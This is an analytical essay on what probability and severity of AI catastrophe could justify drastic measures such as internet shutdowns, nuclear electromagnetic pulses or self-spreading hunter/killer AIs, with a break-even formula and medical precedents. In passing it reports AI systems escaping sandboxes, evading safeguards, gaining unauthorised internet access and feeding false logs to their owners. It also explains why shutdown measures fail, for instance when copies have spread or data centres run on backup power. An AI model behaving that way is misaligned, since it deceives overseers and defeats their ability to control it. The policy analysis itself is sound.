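# What level of risk would justify drastic, untested measures against advanced AI

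## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems now write software, operate across computer networks and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some researchers and lawmakers fear that one of them could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Several of the remedies under discussion, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off nuclear weapons in space to burn out the electronics an AI runs on, would do great damage even if the AI had never been a danger. How likely and how severe must the catastrophe be to justify such a remedy, and does anything short of human extinction qualify?

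A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, which is roughly the definition in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). The choice is hardest when officials have only hours to respond to a warning that a rogue AI may be about to cause a disaster. The only remedy fast enough would hurt millions of people, and nobody has ever tried it. Officials may lose the chance to act if they wait, but by acting they may wreck much of the economy over a false alarm, a warning of catastrophe when none was coming.

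RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed something close to this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players formed a mock committee of the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many also thought that if an AI was behind the attack and had spread as far as the scenario supposed, an effective response might be nearly impossible. Because nothing was at stake, the exercise is weak evidence of what a real committee would do, but it is fair evidence that the members would argue about who was attacking and whether the remedy would work at all. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, told Hall in *What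 even is an AI kill switch?* that people have to decide when to pull the lever, and may have to do it before they have all the information.

### The range of measures

A drastic measure is an action against AI systems that itself carries a real chance of causing serious, widespread harm. Many actions against a dangerous AI don't meet this definition. The mildest is for a company to suspend one of its own models, which is easy where the company controls the servers. "You literally unplug a cable," Vermeer told Hall. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep that ability. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would also require a company that received a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights,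 the numbers that make up a trained model, so the model could run again later.

Suspending a model also does harm, though mostly commercial harm. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that firms that rely on a model could have their work disrupted overnight. The harm depends on what the model does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an off switch works well on a system running on known machines, but less well once the system's activity has spread or supports essential services. If a model came to balance an electricity grid or schedule intensive care, suspending it could become a drastic measure even though the switch itself hadn't changed.

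*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out six escalating responses to an escaped system. Operators first try to detect the problem, then revoke the system's credentials, shut down the model, and shut down the facility. The last two steps are a compelled disconnection from the network and disconnection from the electrical grid, which the paper ranks as the least precise and costliest response. Each step can fail in its own way. For example, shutting down the model achieves little if copies already run on machines that the developer does not control, and cutting the grid supply may achieve little because data centres have backup power.

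In a national pause, a government stops companies within its borders from developing more powerful AI systems, usually while existing ones keep running. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have introduced a bill for a temporary pause in the United States, one of the proposals cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026). So far, neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

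An enforced worldwide halt extends the pause to every country and adds inspectors and penalties. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what it might require: tracking advanced chips from factory to data centre, inspecting the data centres, watching for new chip factories, and perhaps closing existing ones. Governments could begin some of this now. Other measures, such as chips that report their own location, don't yet have working prototypes by the paper's assessment, and most of the plans it reviews depend on tools at that early stage. Enforcement can also involve force. In one of those plans, states deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage the projects, including by attacking data centres.

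The most drastic measures are a global internet shutdown and nuclear electromagnetic pulses, both of which Vermeer examined for RAND as last resorts. A nuclear warhead exploded high above the ground produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a very large area. Vermeer roughly estimates that it would take about 150 such explosions to cover a tenth of the Earth's land with strong pulses. A measure is untested if nobody has carried it out at the scale or in the conditions in which it would be used, so its effects are largely inferred. A campaign of pulses against computers across whole continents is untested in this sense.

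| Measure | Harm it would do | Can people reverse it? | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending one model | Disrupted work at firms that depend on it | Yes, if the developer keeps the weights | Simple on the developer's own servers; doubtful once copies have spread |
| Cutting power to a data centre | Lost service for everyone who uses the site | Mostly, once power returns | In two recent events, centres that lost grid power ran on backup supply |
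| National pause | Delayed benefits; ground lost to rival countries | Yes, though not the lost time | Only by single companies |
| Enforced worldwide halt | Delayed benefits everywhere; intrusive monitoring; possible conflict with states that refuse | Partly; states can end it, but the lost years stay lost | Never; some of the tools do not exist yet |
| Global internet shutdown | Damage to finance, public safety and industrial control systems | Connections can return; lives lost meanwhile cannot | Never, and Vermeer doubts that a complete one is possible |
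| Nuclear electromagnetic pulses | Ruined power grids and electronics; risk of nuclear retaliation | Barely; repair means replacing equipment across whole regions | Vermeer thinks that only a real pulse would reveal the effects |

The first two rows are not normally drastic, and the last two clearly are. The middle two are debatable. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon will think a long halt would cause many deaths, while someone who expects little from AI will think it would only inconvenience investors.

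In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts emergency responses into three classes by severity. The mildest affects at most a single data centre. The next restricts parts of the infrastructure an AI depends on, such as cloud regions or stretches of network. The most severe shuts down power and other critical infrastructure over wide areas, and he expects it to affect billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. He also thinks a response limited to two or three data centres would seldom be needed, because an AI that had spread beyond one would probably have spread to many. If he is right, officials could have to move suddenly from a mild response to a severe one, rather than working down the table one row at a time.

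### Emergency response and preventive halt

People use "shutting AI down" to mean either an emergency response to a system that is already out of control or a preventive halt to development before any such system exists. These decisions have little in common. Barnett and colleagues treat them separately, covering planned halts in the body of their paper and emergency shutdown in an appendix.

Two companies have supplied small examples of each. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 because one of them had got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay,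 which was meant to give the company more time to guard against what a model might do.

An emergency and a preventive halt differ in the evidence available and the time to weigh it. In an emergency, officials can examine a particular system's logs and count its victims, though this evidence may mislead them. Colgan and colleagues imagine a commercial hacking agent, running in rented space at a data centre, that breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds false logs to the firm that owns it. Officials would be asking what the agent is doing and whether they can find it. Supporters of a preventive halt have to rely on forecasts about systems that nobody has built, but they have months or years to debate those forecasts.

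A remedy for one problem may be useless against the other. Nautilus describes a proposal to replace chips that can train new models with chips that can only run existing ones, for about ten years. That might well prevent a more dangerous successor, but it would not stop a rogue system already at large, because the replacement chips could still run it. A blackout that stopped today's rogue AI would not keep another laboratory from building a worse one the next year.

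Gruetzemacher distinguishes disasters in which people could regain control only by accepting extreme losses from those in which they could not regain it at all. Emergency plans are for the first kind. The second kind can only be prevented beforehand, whether by halting development or by hardening power stations, networks and food supplies so that an AI could not take them over.

Timing connects the two decisions. Barnett and colleagues suspect that governments may not consider a halt until an emergency has frightened them. In one of their plans, the Last-minute Wake-up, the world deals with an acute crisis first and then brings in global controls on computing. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now, without waiting for another warning shot. The disagreement is partly about option value, the worth of keeping a choice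 open until more is known. Those who favour a halt say it keeps open the choice to build advanced AI later, while those who would wait say they can still choose to halt later, which is true only for as long as a halt would still work.

### Extinction and the catastrophes short of it

Three terms separate the outcomes that people fear, and writers on AI often slide between them.

Extinction is the death of all human beings. It would happen, for example, if a rogue AI released one engineered disease after another until nobody was left.

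A survivable catastrophe is a disaster, however large, after which humanity as a whole lives on and can recover. For example, a cyberattack that blacked out several countries for a year and killed fifty million people would be a survivable catastrophe if the survivors restored the power grid and their governments.

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, such as through lasting subjection or a collapse from which it never recovers. If an AI took charge of every army and factory and never again let people decide anything important, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Gruetzemacher notes that a permanent loss of control could have this kind of outcome, leaving humanity marginal for good rather than extinct.

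The boundaries are clearer on paper than in practice, because people might not know for decades whether humanity would recover from a collapse. The worst of the drastic measures also belong on this scale, since deliberately blacking out half the world would be a survivable catastrophe at best.

That last fact gives the extinction-only rule much of its appeal. The rule holds that drastic measures are justified only when the threat is extinction, and never when it is a survivable catastrophe. The strongest argument for it concerns the people the measures would kill. If officials black out a continent to stop an AI that would otherwise have killed everyone, the hospital patients who die in the blackout would soon have died anyway. If the AI would have killed only one person in ten, most of those patients would have survived, and officials have killed them to save other people, based on a forecast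 and using an untested measure. A defender of the rule can add that people can rebuild and learn after even a terrible catastrophe, but not after extinction. The political argument for the rule is that a government allowed to black out a continent for any sufficiently large disaster will tend to judge that the disasters it faces are large enough.

Under this rule, a threat of extinction is necessary for drastic action but not sufficient, so a defender of the rule may still refuse to detonate warheads over a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. The rule also does not restrict the mild measures, so a company may suspend a model for any reason. But read literally, it rules out drastic action against permanent subjection, because subjection is not extinction. Some people drawn to the rule would presumably want to widen it to cover every existential catastrophe.

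Writers on emergency responses tend to set a looser threshold. Gruetzemacher would reserve the most severe class of measures for "imminent human disempowerment", which need not kill anyone. Vermeer thinks nuclear pulses would make sense only against an existential threat to humanity or to the United States government, which could fall without its citizens dying.

### Probability and severity

A risk threshold is the probability, for a harm of a given severity, above which a measure is considered justified. It needs both a probability and a severity. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted development paused. The severity is clear, but nobody could derive a threshold from the answers, because "moderate" might mean 1 per cent to one respondent and 30 per cent to another.

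Judging a risk requires both its severity and its probability, and greater severity can offset a lower probability. A 10 per cent chance of a million deaths and a 0.1 per cent chance of a hundred million both come to 100,000 expected deaths, which is the number of deaths multiplied by the chance that they happen. People disagree about whether the two risks therefore deserve the same response, and they disagree more sharply when the larger number is everyone alive.

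The threshold also depends on the measure. Suspending a model for a weekend would be justified at a far lower chance of disaster than cutting off a country's electricity, because the suspension does so little harm if the alarm proves false. The simplest way to compare a measure's benefit and harm is the break-even probability, the probability of catastrophe at which the expected benefit equals the expected harm. If a blackout would certainly kill one million people and would certainly prevent a disaster that kills a hundred million, and if only deaths count, the break-even probability is 1 per cent. The threshold can differ from this figure, since someone who thinks it worse to kill people than to fail to save them will require a higher probability before acting.

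Finally, the probability has to be the chance of catastrophe if nobody takes the measure, and it has to cover a stated period. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe within a week would be an emergency, but the same chance by the end of the century would not.

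## Untested emergency options and the conditions for using them

Officials can justify a drastic measure only if it has some chance of working, however high the risk of catastrophe. As Vermeer complained in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" and rarely check whether the options would work or would do as much damage as they prevented.

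Vermeer's November 2025 paper for RAND examines three options: nuclear electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools built to fight a rogue AI. He chose them because each could conceivably reach the whole world, and because the United States might be able to use them at short notice without lengthy talks with other countries. He excluded cutting the power to particular data centres because it was too local. He briefly considered microwave weapons and strikes on power and computing sites, but judged both hard to extend to the whole globe. He also left out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, although he thinks such methods are probably critical to any overall strategy.

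His findings therefore apply to an extreme case. The rogue AI has spread across the world, or soon will, and somebody has determined that it poses a "likely, imminent, and catastrophic risk" to human well-being and to the survival of the US government. Vermeer doesn't put a number on "likely" or explain how anyone would determine it. He assumes officials have already decided the risk is high enough and asks what they could do next.

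### Nuclear electromagnetic pulses

Few other options would let one country disable as much electronic equipment as quickly as a campaign of electromagnetic pulses. But Vermeer thinks such a campaign would make sense only if four conditions were all met.

The pulses would have to damage enough of the electronics the AI depends on. A strong pulse can destroy small components, but ordinary building materials weaken it considerably, and the large computing sites that would be the main targets may be especially well shielded. Power lines are more vulnerable, so an attack might cut off the AI's electricity even if it left the processors intact. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how much damage the pulses would do without setting one off.

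The United States would also need enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them. Vermeer supposes that one explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. He therefore estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land, which totals about 150 million square kilometres, would take 150 explosions, though he calls this an extreme, notional example. Fewer would be needed if officials had less ground to cover or accepted weaker pulses, but weaker pulses would make it even less certain that the electronics would fail. He assumes that there would be enough weapons for a short list of small targets, such as all the data centres in one country, but thinks officials with such a list would probably do better to cut the power to those sites, which would be less harmful.

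The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity. The pulses would destroy much of the computing, telephone and electrical equipment that people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. If the AI recovered and people didn't, the attack would have helped the AI. Because of the damage to humanity, Vermeer would consider pulses only against "an existential threat" to humanity or the US government.

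Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. They would see American warheads on the way and then lose their own power grids, which is how a surprise nuclear attack would begin. Vermeer thinks even friendly countries might respond in kind unless the United States had credibly communicated its intentions. That communication takes time, but the main attraction of pulses was that one country could use them quickly on its own.

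Vermeer concludes that all four conditions may be extremely unlikely to be met at once, especially if the pulses have to cover the globe. He gives no probabilities. As an illustration, if each condition independently had a 50 per cent chance of being met, all four would be met about 6 per cent of the time.

Vermeer's condition about existential threats covers both human extinction and the fall of a single government. The second would normally be a survivable catastrophe, so anyone who thinks only the risk of extinction justifies drastic measures must reject one of the two cases Vermeer would allow.

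Using the pulses against an AI that could topple the US government could be defended on the grounds that such an AI might soon do much worse, and afterwards there might be nobody left who could organise a response. But in that case the government's fall matters mainly as a step towards a larger disaster, and officials would still have to estimate how likely that disaster was. They would also have a conflict of interest, because they would belong to the government under threat. The pulses would cover a tenth of the Earth's land, which is considerably more than the whole of the United States, so many of the people under them would be foreigners with much less to lose from that government's fall.

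### Internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet globally would harm everything that depends on it, including traffic control and military functions. Vermeer expects massive economic harm if nobody has prepared, and harm to people's well-being that would depend on which services failed and for how long.

A 2024 outage gave a small, accidental indication of what a deliberate internet shutdown could do. A faulty software update from a single cybersecurity firm grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and disrupted hospitals and government offices, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). The outage affected only computers running that firm's product, and engineers could still coordinate repairs over the internet, which they couldn't do in a deliberate shutdown.

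The benefits of shutting down the internet are doubtful. Vermeer thinks a temporary disruption may be feasible, but that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to matter. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies already running would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them by other means while their own communications were down. He also doubts that the United States could do it unless other governments and companies promptly agreed, which weakens one of his two reasons for considering it.

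At best, a shutdown would therefore give officials more time. Whether that was worth the damage would depend on what they could do with it. A few days might be extremely valuable if they could find and delete the copies. Otherwise, they would eventually have to choose between living without the internet and reconnecting the AI.

### AI tools against a rogue AI

Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool. One, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would seek out the rogue AI and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than pulses or a shutdown, and they would do less damage to physical infrastructure. They are also highly speculative, and he thinks it is too early even to state most of the technical requirements for digital vermin.

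Both kinds would have to break into and run on other people's computers, possibly including those of hospitals and power companies, and might themselves get out of control. Vermeer suspects that a hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its opponent to beat it, in which case nobody could build one that was both effective and safely under human control. He thinks defenders might be able to make up for the restrictions on their tool by giving it whole data centres to work with, while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power.

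He considers an off switch for the digital vermin desirable but optional, partly because the rogue AI might exploit it and partly because cleaning up afterwards might be a secondary concern. Officials who left it out would be fighting one self-spreading program by releasing another that they could not recall. Such a tool carries a real chance of serious, widespread harm, so it counts as a drastic measure even though it causes no explosions or power cuts.

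Vermeer would combine the options, starting with AI tools, adding an internet shutdown to limit the AI's spread, and keeping electromagnetic pulses as a last resort. He warns that even the combination might fail. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most because there is no remedy.

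People who want to halt AI development can reasonably cite this last conclusion, since preventing a disaster is worth more when nobody can stop it once it has begun. Their opponents can reply that the poor quality of the remedies is not evidence of how likely the disaster is. Vermeer did not compare ways of preventing it, so his paper gives no reason to prefer a halt to, say, better safety research.

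### How much the lack of testing matters

People in medicine have thought harder than those in most other fields about when to use something that hasn't been properly tested. *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials* (Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues, 2022), guidance for the World Health Organization (WHO), calls an intervention unproven if there is too little evidence of its safety or effectiveness to justify regular use. It separates new uses of a proven treatment from treatments that have no proven use. It also defines an intervention by how people use it, so taking aspirin for a headache and taking it to prevent a heart attack are two different interventions, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

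The same distinction applies to AI. Engineers know how to turn off a data centre, but turning one off to stop a rogue AI is a new use of a familiar procedure. A worldwide campaign of nuclear pulses has no proven use. The closest thing to evidence is the 1962 Starfish Prime test, in which the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific and some street lights failed in Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometres away. The test showed that a pulse can do damage at a great distance, but it is weak evidence of what one would do to a modern data centre.

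Officials would usually know more about the harm a drastic measure would do than about its benefit. Hospitals and cities have been through blackouts, so planners have some basis for estimating the effects of a longer and wider one, but nobody has seen any measure defeat a globally distributed rogue AI. Doubt about whether a measure would work raises the risk threshold, because a measure with only an even chance of working needs twice the probability of catastrophe to break even as one that is certain to work. The estimate of harm could also be too low, because no one has seen several continents lose power at once.

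A rule that officials should never use an untested measure of this size seems too strong. If an AI were about to kill everyone and only an untested measure had any chance of stopping it, the lack of testing would be a poor reason to do nothing. Officials should still ask what conditions an untested measure should meet, and two debates from other fields can help answer that question.

### The conditions for unproven Ebola treatments

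In August 2014, West Africa was experiencing the largest Ebola outbreak on record. Several drugs had shown promise in animals, but nobody had established whether they were safe or effective in people. WHO asked 12 advisers, including ethicists, doctors and a patient-safety advocate, whether doctors could use the drugs anyway. WHO's *Ethical considerations for use of unregistered interventions for Ebola viral disease* (2014) reports that the panel unanimously agreed they could, under certain conditions, both for patients and for people at high risk of developing the disease.

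WHO later turned its approach into a short list of criteria. According to WHO's *Notes for the record* (2018), a group of experts applied these criteria to five drugs during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most of the conditions in the two documents have some equivalent for AI.

| Condition for an unproven Ebola treatment | Does it carry over to a drastic measure against AI? |
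|---|---|
| No proven treatment exists | Yes. Officials should first rule out milder measures, such as cutting power to known sites |
| Laboratory or animal studies support it | Yes, though simulations and tests of components are the nearest equivalent |
| National authorities and an ethics committee approve it | Yes, if they can do so before the emergency |
| Staff can manage the side effects | Yes. People who lose power or communications will need water, medicine and generators |
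| It doesn't draw resources away from measures that work | Yes. Security and prevention should keep their funding |
| Doctors monitor the results and share them | Partly. Officials could end an internet shutdown early, but they couldn't take back a pulse |
| The patient consents | No |

The conditions about evidence affected which drugs the experts convened by WHO would recommend in 2018. ZMapp, a mixture of antibodies, had the strongest evidence. A trial had found a 91.2 per cent probability that adding it to standard care was better than standard care alone, short of the 97.5 per cent the trial required as proof. The experts judged that its benefits outweighed its risks. They accepted a second antibody mixture, made by Regeneron, only where ZMapp or the antiviral remdesivir was unavailable. They wanted more data before recommending an antibody called mAb114.

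*A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Ebola Virus Disease Therapeutics* (Mulangu et al., 2019) later reversed this ranking. About half of the patients on ZMapp or remdesivir died, compared with about a third of those on mAb114 or the Regeneron mixture. The experts had ranked the better drugs lower despite having animal studies, some human data and long experience of the disease. Doctors discovered this only because WHO had pressed for trials alongside emergency use. Officials choosing between an internet shutdown and an AI tool would have much less evidence, and might never be able to run a trial that would correct their mistakes.

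Independent approval can be quick, even in an emergency. WHO held a three-hour teleconference with the 2014 panel and gave members another 24 hours for written comments. An AI crisis could leave no time even for that, but reviewers could meet years beforehand and agree on the circumstances in which officials might use each measure. They would then at least not have to work out the ethics during the crisis.

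The AI case is much weaker on diagnosis. Doctors could establish that a patient had Ebola, and they knew that the disease killed a large share of those who caught it. Officials who receive a warning about a rogue AI may not know whether it is out of control, how far it has spread or what it would do if left alone. The panel did approve preventive treatment for people who weren't yet ill, so the precedent doesn't require certainty. But the people it covered faced a high and fairly well-understood risk, so it offers little support for drastic action on a remote possibility.

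The consent condition clearly does not carry over. WHO's panel wanted the patient to make the final choice. Nobody can ask each of the billions of people who rely on the internet whether they would accept a shutdown, and nobody who objected could opt out. The panel allowed family or community to consent for an unconscious patient, but that is a weak precedent for deciding on the public's behalf in an emergency, for two reasons. First, an unconscious patient receives the drug's benefit as well as its risk, whereas someone who dies in a blackout gains nothing from it. Second, the public isn't incapacitated now, so legislatures could debate the measures in advance and governments could ask other countries what they would tolerate. Such political authorisation would be weaker than consent but better than a secret decision.

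Medical ethics poses a further obstacle. Epidemic Ethics (2022) reports that Ignacio Mastroleo, the lead writer of WHO's 2022 guidance, argued that authorities must forbid some unproven interventions even in an emergency, such as those likely to cause harm. Drastic measures are harmful or dangerous by definition, so a strict reading would rule out nearly all of them. He more plausibly meant interventions likely to do more harm than good, since doctors amputate limbs to save lives. But an Ebola drug still differs from a nuclear pulse in how certain the harm is. The panel accepted drugs whose side effects in people were unknown, and animal studies gave it some reason to hope they would be mild. Officials who fired the warheads would know they were going to hurt a great many people.

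### The geoengineering emergency argument

Solar geoengineering is closer in scale to the measures that Vermeer examined than the Ebola drugs were, since doctors gave those to one patient at a time. It means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space, for example by spraying sulphur particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it on a scale that would affect the climate. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen called for research into it in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*. He thought cutting emissions would be far better, but he doubted that governments would cut them enough.

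Other supporters made this into an argument about emergencies. They argued that the world may one day have to choose between geoengineering, which would be bad, and a climate catastrophe, which would be worse. Geoengineering won't be an option then unless scientists have already studied it, so they should start now. Someone could make this argument from option value, in almost the same words, for preparing an internet shutdown or a hunter/killer AI.

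The philosopher Stephen Gardiner criticised this argument in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), partly because it assumes an emergency in which geoengineering is the only way out. Geoengineering might not fix the real emergency, or people might cope better through other preparations, such as adapting to a warmer climate or helping refugees. Plans for fighting a rogue AI have the same weakness when they assume an AI that only a global measure could stop. Vermeer assumed such a case and still found that the global measures would probably fail, which suggests that Gardiner was right to distrust the assumption that a remedy would be available.

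Gardiner is also troubled that the people who propose to equip future generations for a climate emergency belong to the generation that is causing it, and could still cut their emissions. Research into geoengineering may let them feel that they have done their share while they pass the danger on. He calls this kind of convenient reasoning moral corruption. AI raises a similar concern, because some of the companies and governments that would draw up emergency plans are also building the systems that might cause an emergency. If having a shutdown plan led them to take more risks, even a good plan could increase the overall danger.

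He also doubts that a programme would remain limited to research, because it acquires money, staff and supporters who may come to favour using what it has developed. He thinks that people who choose a lesser evil may still have done something terrible, particularly if they brought about the situation that forced the choice.

These are serious objections, but fire brigades haven't made people careless enough to justify abolishing them, and research can also discourage the use of a measure. Vermeer's study, for example, gave no reason to favor nuclear pulses. Gardiner's worries apply more strongly to building emergency measures than to researching them. A self-spreading program kept ready for release would be dangerous even if no AI ever went rogue, because somebody could steal it or release it by mistake. A sensible condition to take from Gardiner is that a government preparing a drastic measure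 should work at least as hard to make it unnecessary.

Governments could also introduce geoengineering gradually over years and monitor the temperature as they went, whereas a warning about AI may leave only hours to act. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 provided a rough natural trial of geoengineering by cooling the planet about half a degree Celsius for a year or two, but no comparable event has tested the AI measures.

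### Drills and partial trials

Governments could still learn much before an emergency, and drills are the cheapest way to start. RAND's exercise with a mock security committee tested whether people could agree on a response, and companies have begun holding their own exercises. Citing the news site Axios, *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) describes AI companies rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that shuts down banking, the internet or even power and water. Lawson is critical and sees the same pattern as in debates about cybersecurity, where news media treat a frightening scenario as evidence of the threat. He is right that a drill can't show how probable a catastrophe is, but it can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to give the order.

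The legal process for shutting down an AI is an obvious thing to rehearse. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not currently cut off a rogue AI's electricity fast enough by lawful means. Unless the companies involved cooperated, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Most current proposals address who should decide to stop an AI but neglect how to carry out the decision. A government could prepare a mock court order and measure how long a willing data centre took to stop its machines, including those on backup power. Any emergency plan that allowed less time than that would need to be revised.

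Partial trials could also show how much harm a wider shutdown would do. For example, a hospital could work without an internet connection for a day, or a town's shops could practise taking payments offline. Such trials would also reduce the harm, since the hospital would learn which records it needed on paper. But they would probably make a real shutdown look easier than it would be. A hospital that ran short of blood during a trial could get more from the next town, but in a global shutdown the next town would have the same problem.

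Testing whether a measure would defeat an AI is harder. Engineers could try a hunter/killer tool against another AI on an isolated network, but isolation can fail. In July 2026, according to Gulf News, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blamed extremely lax security. If he is right, a better-protected trial might be reasonably safe, though it would still involve a program designed to break into computers and spread. Success would prove only that the tool could beat the AI in the trial, and the AI in a real emergency might be more capable.

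Nuclear pulses are the hardest option to test. Laboratories can expose equipment to simulated pulses, and Vermeer cites experiments in which shielding and surge protectors reduced the damage. A realistic test would require exploding a warhead at high altitude, which the United States and many other countries agreed not to do in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. However, the nuclear powers could rehearse the warning they would have to give before any launch, and find out whether a message about a rogue AI would persuade a rival not to launch its own missiles.

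## How to calculate the risk at which a drastic measure is worth its harm

Doctors face a small version of this problem whenever they treat someone before they are sure of the diagnosis. Blood thinners prevent dangerous clots but can cause severe bleeding, so a patient who almost certainly has no clot is better off without them. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a risky treatment does more good than harm. Officials can use the same calculation to find the break-even probability for a drastic measure against AI, but they would know much less than a doctor about the numbers involved.

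### The break-even formula

Suppose first that officials do nothing. Let p be the probability of the AI catastrophe and L the number of people it would kill. The expected number of deaths is p multiplied by L, or pL.

Now suppose they take the measure. It removes a share e of the AI risk, so the expected deaths from AI fall to p(1 − e)L. But the measure will certainly kill c people, such as hospital patients who die in a blackout. It also has a chance s of setting off a further disaster, such as a nuclear war, that kills D people. That adds sD expected deaths.

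On average, then, the measure saves peL lives and costs c + sD. The break-even probability, p*, is the value of p at which these are equal:

p* = (c + sD) / (eL)

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, used almost the same equation to check whether American precautions against another attack like 11 September 2001 were worth the money. They multiplied the probability of an attack by the loss it would cause and by the share of the risk that a precaution removed, then subtracted the precaution's cost. They did not need s or D, because a barrier in front of a cockpit door is unlikely to start a war. They found that such barriers would be worth their cost if terrorists would otherwise succeed more than once every 200 years.

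The harm of a measure includes any good that it prevents. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which argues for much stricter limits on physics experiments with a tiny chance of causing a disaster, acknowledges an obvious criticism that its argument counts the possible harm of the experiments but not their benefits. The break-even probability for a long halt to AI development would likewise be too low if the calculation left out the cures that the halt would delay.

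### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A measure would certainly kill 10 million people and has a 5 per cent chance of setting off a disaster that kills 1 billion. That chance adds 50 million expected deaths, so the total expected harm is 60 million deaths. The measure would remove a fifth of the AI risk, so e is 0.2.

If the AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a fifth of that loss is 1.6 billion. The break-even probability is 60 million divided by 1.6 billion, or 3.75 per cent. (This counts some people twice, since anyone who dies in a blackout can't also die at the hands of the AI. Correcting for that lowers the figure only to about 3.6 per cent.)

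If the catastrophe would kill 500 million people, a fifth of the loss is 100 million, and the break-even probability rises to 60 per cent.

If the measure would kill 100 million people, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 300 per cent. Probabilities can't exceed 100 per cent, so no level of risk could justify it. Even if the catastrophe were certain, the measure would on average save 20 million lives and kill 60 million people.

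Stewart and Mueller got a similar result for the armed air marshals on some American flights, who cost $1.2 billion a year. The marshals would be worth that cost only if, without them, terrorists would carry out more than two successful attacks a year. A rate that high is possible, but it is far above any the United States had experienced.

Between the last two cases, the break-even probability reaches exactly 100 per cent. The death toll at that point equals the measure's expected harm divided by the share of the risk it removes, which here is 60 million divided by 0.2, or 300 million deaths. This is the smallest loss that could justify the measure, and even then the catastrophe would have to be certain. If officials thought the catastrophe only 10 per cent likely, it would have to kill at least 3 billion people to justify the measure.

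Medicine has an equivalent calculation. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) worked out how high the risk of another clot had to be for treatment to be worthwhile in patients who had already had one. They assumed that the patients definitely had the underlying condition, and divided the harm of the treatment by its effectiveness.

The harm that a measure does therefore sets a minimum severity for the disasters that could justify it. Officials shouldn't black out a continent to prevent a disaster that would kill a few thousand people, and that conclusion doesn't depend on treating extinction as special. But the minimum in the example is the death of less than 4 per cent of the world's population, which is far short of extinction, so anyone who wants to reserve the measure for threats of extinction needs another argument.

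If a measure is harmful enough, the arithmetic alone leads to the extinction-only rule. For example, if the expected harm were 1.6 billion deaths and e were still 0.2, only a loss of at least 8 billion lives, the entire population, could justify the measure.

### Suspending a single model

Suspending one model mostly costs money, so weighing that cost against the lives at risk requires putting a dollar value on a life. US policymakers use about $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that value, a suspension that cost businesses $1 billion would do as much harm as 100 deaths.

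Suppose, again with invented figures, that such a suspension would remove half the risk from the model and cause no other disaster. The smallest expected loss that could justify it is then 200 deaths. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the break-even probability is 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000.

These figures are so low that a company could reasonably suspend a model over a threat far less severe than extinction. But they assume a single suspension, and the losses would soon add up if a company suspended its models after every faint suspicion.

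The formula is less useful when the threat is extinction. The break-even probability for the same suspension is then one in 40 million, and nobody can tell a risk that small from zero.

The exchange rate between dollars and deaths also matters for drastic measures. At $10 million per death, if an internet shutdown did $10 trillion of economic damage, that would count as another million deaths.

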